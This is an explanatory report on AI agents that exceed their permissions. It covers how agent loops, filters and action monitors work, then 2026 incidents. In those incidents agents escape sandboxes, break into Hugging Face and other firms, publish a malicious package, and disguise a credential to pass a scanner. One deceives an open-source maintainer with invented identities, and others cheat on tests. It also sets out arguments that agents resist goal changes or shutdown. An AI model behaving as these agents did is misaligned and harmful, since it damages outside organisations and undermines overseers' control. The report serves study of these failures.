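# Safety controls for AI systems that hold on to goals or bypass procedures

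## What is an AI agent, and what does an output filter check?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task in a series of steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a database. Companies and individuals use agents to fix programs, sort files, answer customers and run experiments. An agent may now work for hours or days without anyone watching each step.

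Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent produces output that changes things. Agents "do not merely describe actions, they perform them" (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). One agent in the study had no tool for deleting emails. When someone who was not its owner pressed it to delete one anyway, it eventually reset its whole email client, with that person's approval, and lost access to its mail.

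Some agents have kept pursuing a task after they should have stopped, and some have bypassed permissions or approvals to finish it. The safeguard most people have encountered, a filter that blocks prohibited content, arose from a separate concern that people would misuse the models.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Suppose the manager of a small office tells an agent to tidy a shared archive by putting loose files into folders by year and removing duplicates. She works with the model through a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and permissions and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they would be much the same for the archive.

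The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The manager's sentence is a small part of it. Codex's harness also adds general instructions, a list of the available tools, the folder the agent is working in, and a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command. Each item is labelled with a role, which indicates how much priority it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

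The model then produces a response, often starting with a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. If the response contains a tool call, a structured request such as "list the files in this folder", the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no tool call, which ends the turn. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run.

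Tool calls pass through the harness, so it is a natural place to put limits, either as text in the prompt or as a sandbox. A description of permissions in the prompt works only as far as the model follows it. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, should work whatever the model produces. The prompt and the sandbox may not cover the same actions. Bolin points out that in Codex, the sandbox described in the prompt applies only to the built-in command-line tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

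### The context window

Codex resends the conversation with every call, so the prompt grows at each step. Every model has a context window that limits this growth. The window is the maximum number of tokens (roughly, words or fragments of words) the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts up to 1 million tokens and produces up to 128,000, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

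Long runs fill even a window of that size, and performance drops before the window is full. Anthropic reports that all models recall information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, though some decline more gradually than others. This is partly because these models use the transformer design, which relates every token to every other. A context of n tokens has n² such pairs, so going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the number of pairs from a million to ten billion. Training data also contributes, because it contains more short sequences than long ones.

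Harnesses therefore compact long runs. When the conversation nears a set length, the model summarises it and the run continues from the summary instead of the full record. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Some agents also write notes to a file and read them later, or hand parts of a job to sub-agents that return only a summary of their work.

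All of this loses some information. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, the office manager might have said in her first message that the legal folder was off limits. Four hours into the run, that instruction can affect what the agent does only if the summary kept it.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from its training, and most explanations of why agents overstep mention one training method, reinforcement learning. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. The model attempts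 a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely next time. In one variant, the score reflects what human raters prefer, which the report calls a flawed proxy for good behaviour. Another variant uses tasks with answers that a developer can verify, such as mathematics problems or code. Either way, the score covers only what the grader measures. If a grader gave an agent full marks for a tidy archive without checking how the agent produced it, training would strengthen careful and careless methods alike. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

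### How an output filter works

An output filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks prohibited content. The name is slightly misleading, since many filters examine the user's prompt as well as the response. The filter is separate from the model, and a developer adds it when turning the model into a finished product.

The main part of an output filter is a classifier, here a second AI system that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers from rules written in plain language. One rule might be that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemicals on the strictest schedule of the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial training examples, and the classifier learns from these to tell allowed text from forbidden text.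 It then gives each piece of text a score, in effect an estimate of how likely the text is to break the rules, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

A classifier that checks only the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, but it cannot catch a bad answer to an innocent-looking question. A classifier that checks only the response may pass an answer that looks harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks with one classifier that uses the prompt to score the response in batches as the model writes it.

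Such a filter has to run on every conversation, so the amount of computation it uses matters. The final system runs a very light test on the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text) for all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more computation. By Anthropic's figures, the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

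These classifiers exist to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Claude Fable 5 came out with classifiers for a wider range of requests, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier detects such a request, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. All of these classifiers are meant to keep the model from helping a user who might cause harm.

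### False alarms and misses

A filter's false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of prohibited items it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A better classifier can lower both rates, but someone still has to choose its threshold.

Developers often set a filter's threshold by deciding how many refusals they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for one version of their system so that it refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system refused 0.05% in live use. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead tuned the filters to be cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, though they fired in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred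 dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Choosing a threshold is partly a judgement about how much disruption to biologists' work is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

Developers seldom publish a filter's false-alarm rate and miss rate together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both for a related tool, a classifier that checks an agent's proposed actions instead of its prose. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine. Its fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which is more interruption than most people would tolerate. Because 52 cases is a small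 sample, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

These percentages are easy to misread because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an office's agents take 100,000 actions in a month, then at the published rates the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and let 17 through. It would also stop about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks would be false alarms, which is roughly the rate at which people stop taking alarms seriously.

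### A locked folder

While working in the archive, the agent tries to move a file and gets a "permission denied" error. It could leave that folder alone, finish the rest and report the problem. Or it could retry the move, try a different command and spend an hour on other approaches, all with the access the manager gave it. The second response is an example of goal persistence, which means continuing to pursue an objective despite obstacles, the passage of time or new instructions. Much of this persistence is welcome, since an agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use.

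Or the agent might come across an administrator's password in an old settings file and log in with it. This is procedure-breaking, which means going around a rule, permission, approval step or technical boundary meant to bind the agent. The agent moves the file and tells the manager that her archive is tidy, but it has left its scope, which is the set of systems, data and actions she authorised for the task.

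The example is invented, but it closely resembles real incidents. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it works on the user's request but takes steps the user would not approve. Agents seem to become more persistent as they become more capable. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer model for long tasks often kept trying. A filter that screens for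 weapons recipes would not block an agent from moving a file.

### Kinds of control

The office could have given the agent an account that could open only the folders it needed, and kept passwords where it could not find them. Such limits on access, including sandboxes, do not depend on the model behaving well. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a confined agent cannot do jobs that require acting on outside systems.

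Monitoring restricts the agent less and instead tracks what it does. In action review, a person or a classifier checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code now does this by default on most plans, using a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Trajectory monitoring checks the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

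Training changes the model itself to make it more likely to report a locked folder than to look for a key. Human authority means that a person can refuse a request, pause a run or end it. This control is limited because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and they cannot keep up when decisions come quickly. Developers use testing to see how the agent responds to a locked folder before it works in a real office, and to find out whether the other controls work.

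Developers usually combine several of these controls, which engineers call defence in depth. After OpenAI paused its long-running model in 2026, it restored limited access with new tests based on the failures it had seen, more training, a monitor that can halt a session, and better ways for users to inspect what the agent has done.

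## When have AI agents gone beyond what they were permitted to do?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed cases in which agents acted outside their scope. In several of them, agents broke into the systems of companies unrelated to the task.

Most of these cases come from tests of hacking ability, although the first to become public did not involve hacking. In these tests, an agent must break into a target computer and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text hidden there, to prove that it succeeded. Developers want to know the most a model could do for an attacker, so they usually switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests. The sandbox is then the main barrier preventing the agent from hacking computers outside the test.

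### A result posted on GitHub

On July 20, OpenAI reported a case involving its long-running internal model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack. Under the contest's own instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After finding a significant improvement, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the result on GitHub.

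The two sets of instructions conflicted, so the choice of GitHub could be seen as a misreading. A misreading is less plausible in the sandbox case, because OpenAI had set the sandbox's restrictions specifically to block outside access.

The damage was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

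In a second episode, the same model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI caught these failures because it had limited the model to a small, monitored internal deployment. It did not report switching off any safeguards beforehand. It paused access, and before restoring it, replayed some of the failures with new safeguards. It judged everything that still got through to be low severity. In one replay, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, so the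 low severity rating seems partly due to luck.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each task requires an agent to break into a program using one particular flaw. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail.

OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could download ready-made code through a shared package server. OpenAI had switched off its hacking classifiers for the test. The agents also ran without the system prompts that customers' agents get and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model that OpenAI had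 trained to be highly persistent.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% are impossible.

Agents had been misusing the package server for months. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late June, agents had gained administrator access to the server, and on July 4 their traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7. It has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

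The best account of what happened next is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test with tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board on the rebuilt server. Another agent, on finding the board, wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

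Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect a grader that would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the check worked.

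On July 10, an agent found valid, publicly available Hugging Face credentials online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal more credentials and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents joined the attack, roughly 95% of them running on the internal model. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some of the few that stayed out may have been busy with other work rather than refusing to join.

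The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, including private material from another hacking test. They also used a stranger's account at a second company to store stolen material, and took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. On July 19, however, agents in later runs broke out of their containers on OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and login credentials.

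Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and went public on July 16, describing "tens of thousands of automated actions" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about odd activity on the package server led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these in response to the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. Five days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model.

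The message counts in this account are more reliable than the findings about motive, because they come from a copy of the board. The findings about motive come from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers warn that it often took the side of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every falsification the researchers found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove confidential details. The researchers noted in the text where this left out anything important.

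### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. The company found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Three of the incidents involved one run each, and the other involved four. Each of the seven runs included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

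All four incidents happened in hacking tests from the same outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off its hacking classifiers, as is standard for such tests, but the models still had their usual safety training.

The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness stopped the abort command from working. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, the agent tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for a way to continue. It came across an outside organisation's machine, found a password there and gained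 administrator access. It then collected more credentials and read one person's private information, stopping only when it ran out of tokens. A working abort command would probably have prevented the intrusion, though trying to quit did not make the agent more careful about whose machine it was using.

In the second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for information about a fictional company and found a real one with a nearly identical name. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Across four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run, it also deleted a user's account. The fact that the company was real did not lead the agent to stop in any of the four runs. In July, Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three it then knew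 about.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the third. To reach its target, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Opening an account there took hundreds of steps, including an attempt to find money for a phone number. Early on, the agent noted that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database.

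The last agent, an internal research model, worked as intended until its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It ran tests to find out whether what it saw was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

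The model backed off without being told to, which is the most encouraging moment in the four incidents, but it may have been a fluke. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It was most worried about Mythos 5. It also pointed out that each agent had worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and not tried to hide what it did. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

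### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents worked in simulated networks, but AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' classifiers. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. They left the simulated networks through the internet access that AISI had given them.

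AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used only one model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, and Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of several per cent.

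Most of the actions were part of an agent's attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them, so the ten runs were not ten independent failures.

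AISI called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

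The institute learned of the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm. The alert came from general network monitoring, as the institute was not monitoring the agents themselves while they worked.

In some runs, the agent overstepped after a faulty prompt led it to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not expected models with safety training to need that instruction. But in other runs, an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

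### Other cases, and how far they generalise

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

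These cases are not a representative sample of what agents do at work. In the most serious ones, someone had told the agent to hack something, the usual classifiers were off, and the task was often impossible as set. Few people who use agents for office work will combine those conditions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. The NanoGPT case is the main exception, since it happened without a hacking task or disabled classifiers.

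The list of cases is probably also incomplete. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and its first search missed one from January. A company that has never searched its records knows little about how its agents have behaved.

### How often do agents try?

AI agents exceed their permissions more often than they cause incidents that reach outsiders. AISI has measured how often models attempt to cheat, which it defines as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on hacking tests in which an automated monitor read each agent's whole trajectory. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat, though none had been prompted to.

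GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. With 475 runs, the figure for GPT-5.4 could be off by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models may mean little. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some attempts. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

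Much of this cheating was milder than the Hugging Face attack. Some agents, for example, searched the internet for published solutions or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Others attacked machines other than their target, including the machine they were running on. When asked afterwards, the agents did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

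It is harder to estimate how often agents cause real incidents. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's July test found them in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The difference may be due more to the tests than to the models, since every agent at AISI had an open internet connection and many of Anthropic's may never have found one.

In another AISI test, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible. The agent wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and used it to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have worked against less well-built systems.

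## How does holding on to a goal differ from breaking a procedure?

Holding on to a goal and breaking a procedure are separate behaviours, but they are easy to mistake for one fault with one remedy because they usually happened together in the 2026 incidents. Agents in those incidents kept working for hours after a task had gone wrong, and they broke into systems they had no permission to use. People often confuse both behaviours with a third, resisting a change of goal.

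In the office example, the agent that kept retrying a locked folder showed goal persistence, and the one that logged in with a password it had found showed procedure-breaking. Goal preservation means acting to stop anyone from changing the agent's goal or ending its run. If the manager writes halfway through the job that she now wants the files sorted by client, not by year, an agent that carries on sorting by year is persisting, and may have overlooked the message. It would be preserving its goal if it deleted the message or removed her ability to stop the run.

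### A two-by-two example

Suppose the manager asks for 100 invoices from one supplier. The agent can technically open every folder, but an office rule requires it to ask before opening the payroll folder.

| | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Persists** | Searches for hours, asks to open the payroll folder and keeps looking elsewhere while it waits | Searches for hours, then opens the payroll folder without asking |
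| **Gives up early** | Finds 40 invoices and stops | Opens the payroll folder first without asking, finds 40 invoices and stops |

The manager wants the behaviour in the top left. The agent in the bottom left broke no rule, so a check for unauthorised actions would not catch it. The agent in the bottom right broke the rule before it met any difficulty.

An agent can try to preserve a goal with or without breaking a procedure. To keep the old filing system, it could write the manager a note arguing for it, which breaks no rule, or it could lock her out of her account.

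*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent broke a rule even though it could have completed every task without doing so. The researchers gave the agent 12 requests for new features and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some versions, comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth request. With the two values swapped, it largely complied.

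A preference for security, probably learned in training, would explain that difference, while a strong drive to finish the task would not. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the same rule, so the result does not hold for every model. Many security engineers would side with the agent in this case, but only the developer had the authority to change the rule.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist changing it

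The worry about goal preservation comes from theory older than today's language models. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. Bostrom (2012) gave a compact version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

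A little notation makes the steps explicit. Let U be a score for how well the world meets the agent's present goal, and let V be the score for a replacement goal. If the agent keeps U, it will later choose whatever it expects to do best by U. If someone switches it to V, it will choose whatever does best by V, which will usually do less well by U. So

E[U | agent keeps U] ≥ E[U | agent switches to V],

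where E stands for the expected value. The agent makes this comparison before the switch, while U is still its goal, so V does not count. If resisting the change has a cost, also measured in U, then resisting is worthwhile whenever the gap between the two sides exceeds that cost.

The inequality does not depend on what U is about, so the argument covers almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on his paper, Omohundro used the example of a robot that only plays chess. Once switched off, the robot plays no more games, so being switched off scores very badly by its own standard. It would try to prevent the shutdown even without any fear of death or dislike of people.

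The argument assumes that the agent has a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, and that this goal extends into the future. It also assumes that the agent chooses actions by predicting their effects on that goal, and that it can foresee the change and do something about it. Omohundro defended the assumption of rational choice by showing how inconsistent preferences can harm an agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. He expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws. That may be true of a system that can rewrite itself, but an agent sorting an archive normally cannot rewrite itself.

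An agent might change its goals even when the assumptions hold. Both authors point out that it might adopt a new goal to make a commitment credible to others, or discard part of a goal that takes up too much storage. An agent might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Omohundro called the tendencies "drives" because he expected them to be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them, so designers might be able to counteract them.

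Bostrom also limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the office agent's final goal is an archive sorted by year, the manager's change of mind threatens that goal. If its final goal is to do what the manager currently wants, sorting by year was only a means, and the agent loses nothing by switching. By the same inequality, the agent would then have a reason to keep taking her instructions.

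### Do current models have goals to protect?

The main objection to applying this argument today is that current models may have no stable goals of their own. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) states that most current systems respond to prompts without maintaining stable goals between interactions. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) similarly argues that a language model treats each turn as a fresh problem and rebuilds its objectives from the latest prompt. If they are right, a model has no lasting goal to defend. However, the first paper is a survey of other research and the second is conceptual, and neither tests the claim.

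The objection is more convincing between runs than within a single run. An agent's harness resends the request and the record of the work at every step, so a goal can last for days even if the model retains nothing between calls. During that run, a goal in the prompt could have much the same effect as a goal of the model's own, depending on how firmly agents hold the goals they are given.

### Goal drift over long runs

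Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed the fund's portfolio and had one goal in its system prompt, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter of trading. The agent then received news articles, and emails from the fund's staff and investors, that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change.

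The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in stocks matching its assigned goal when it is under pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. After 30 steps, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue its assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

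In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while as a means to the real goal, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were also more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

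To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If so, the drift in the harder version was itself a form of persistence, since the agent lost its main goal by continuing to pursue a temporary one.

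Newer models hold their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, continued in the wrong direction when run without extended reasoning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

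The effect was weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models that took over a drifting run there recovered. A low drift score is not always good, because in this test it meant that agents resisted pressure to treat the sickest patients first. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold their goals more firmly may be harder to correct.

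Compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, can also cause drift, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. If the summary left out the manager's instruction about the legal folder and the agent then opened the folder, it would look as if the agent had ignored her, even though the instruction was no longer in its context.

Both investment studies cover only goals that came from a prompt, so they cannot settle whether models also have goals from training. Arike and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. This is evidence that models have some goals of their own to protect, but it doesn't show that such goals drive what models do in ordinary agent work.

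### Failures to persist

Agents also stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built PushBench, which measures whether an agent keeps going until it has done a stated amount of work. In one part, the agent must find a given number of items in a software project, such as 50 files that fit a description. A separate program checks each item and counts only valid ones that the agent has not already submitted. Each item is fairly easy, so a failure is more likely to come from poor persistence than from lack of skill.

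Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items. When the target was 100, each completed three of nine. When a second prompt had them keep a checklist of what they had found and what remained, the success counts were the same. With only nine tasks, the drop for either agent alone could be due to chance.

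The tests with simpler harnesses reveal more about the cause. With a standard harness, GPT-4.1 mini completed 1 of 36 tasks, and 88% of its submissions were duplicates. It completed 3 when the harness blocked it from finishing before reaching the target, and 26 when the harness also kept track of submitted items and searched pages and filtered out repeats. Forcing the agent to continue achieved little by itself because the agent used the extra time to repeat work, so much of what looked like giving up was the agent losing track of what it had already done.

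Agents can fail more dramatically in longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model falls into a loop of mistakes, from which it rarely recovers. These collapses are not clearly linked to how full the context window is.

These results suggest that agents are not relentless by nature. Most of the models tested are older than those in the July incidents, and newer ones appear to persist more. But an agent can still hold on to a task for hours in one setting and lose count in another, so persistence needs to be measured for each model and kind of task.

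### What METR's Frontier Risk Report found

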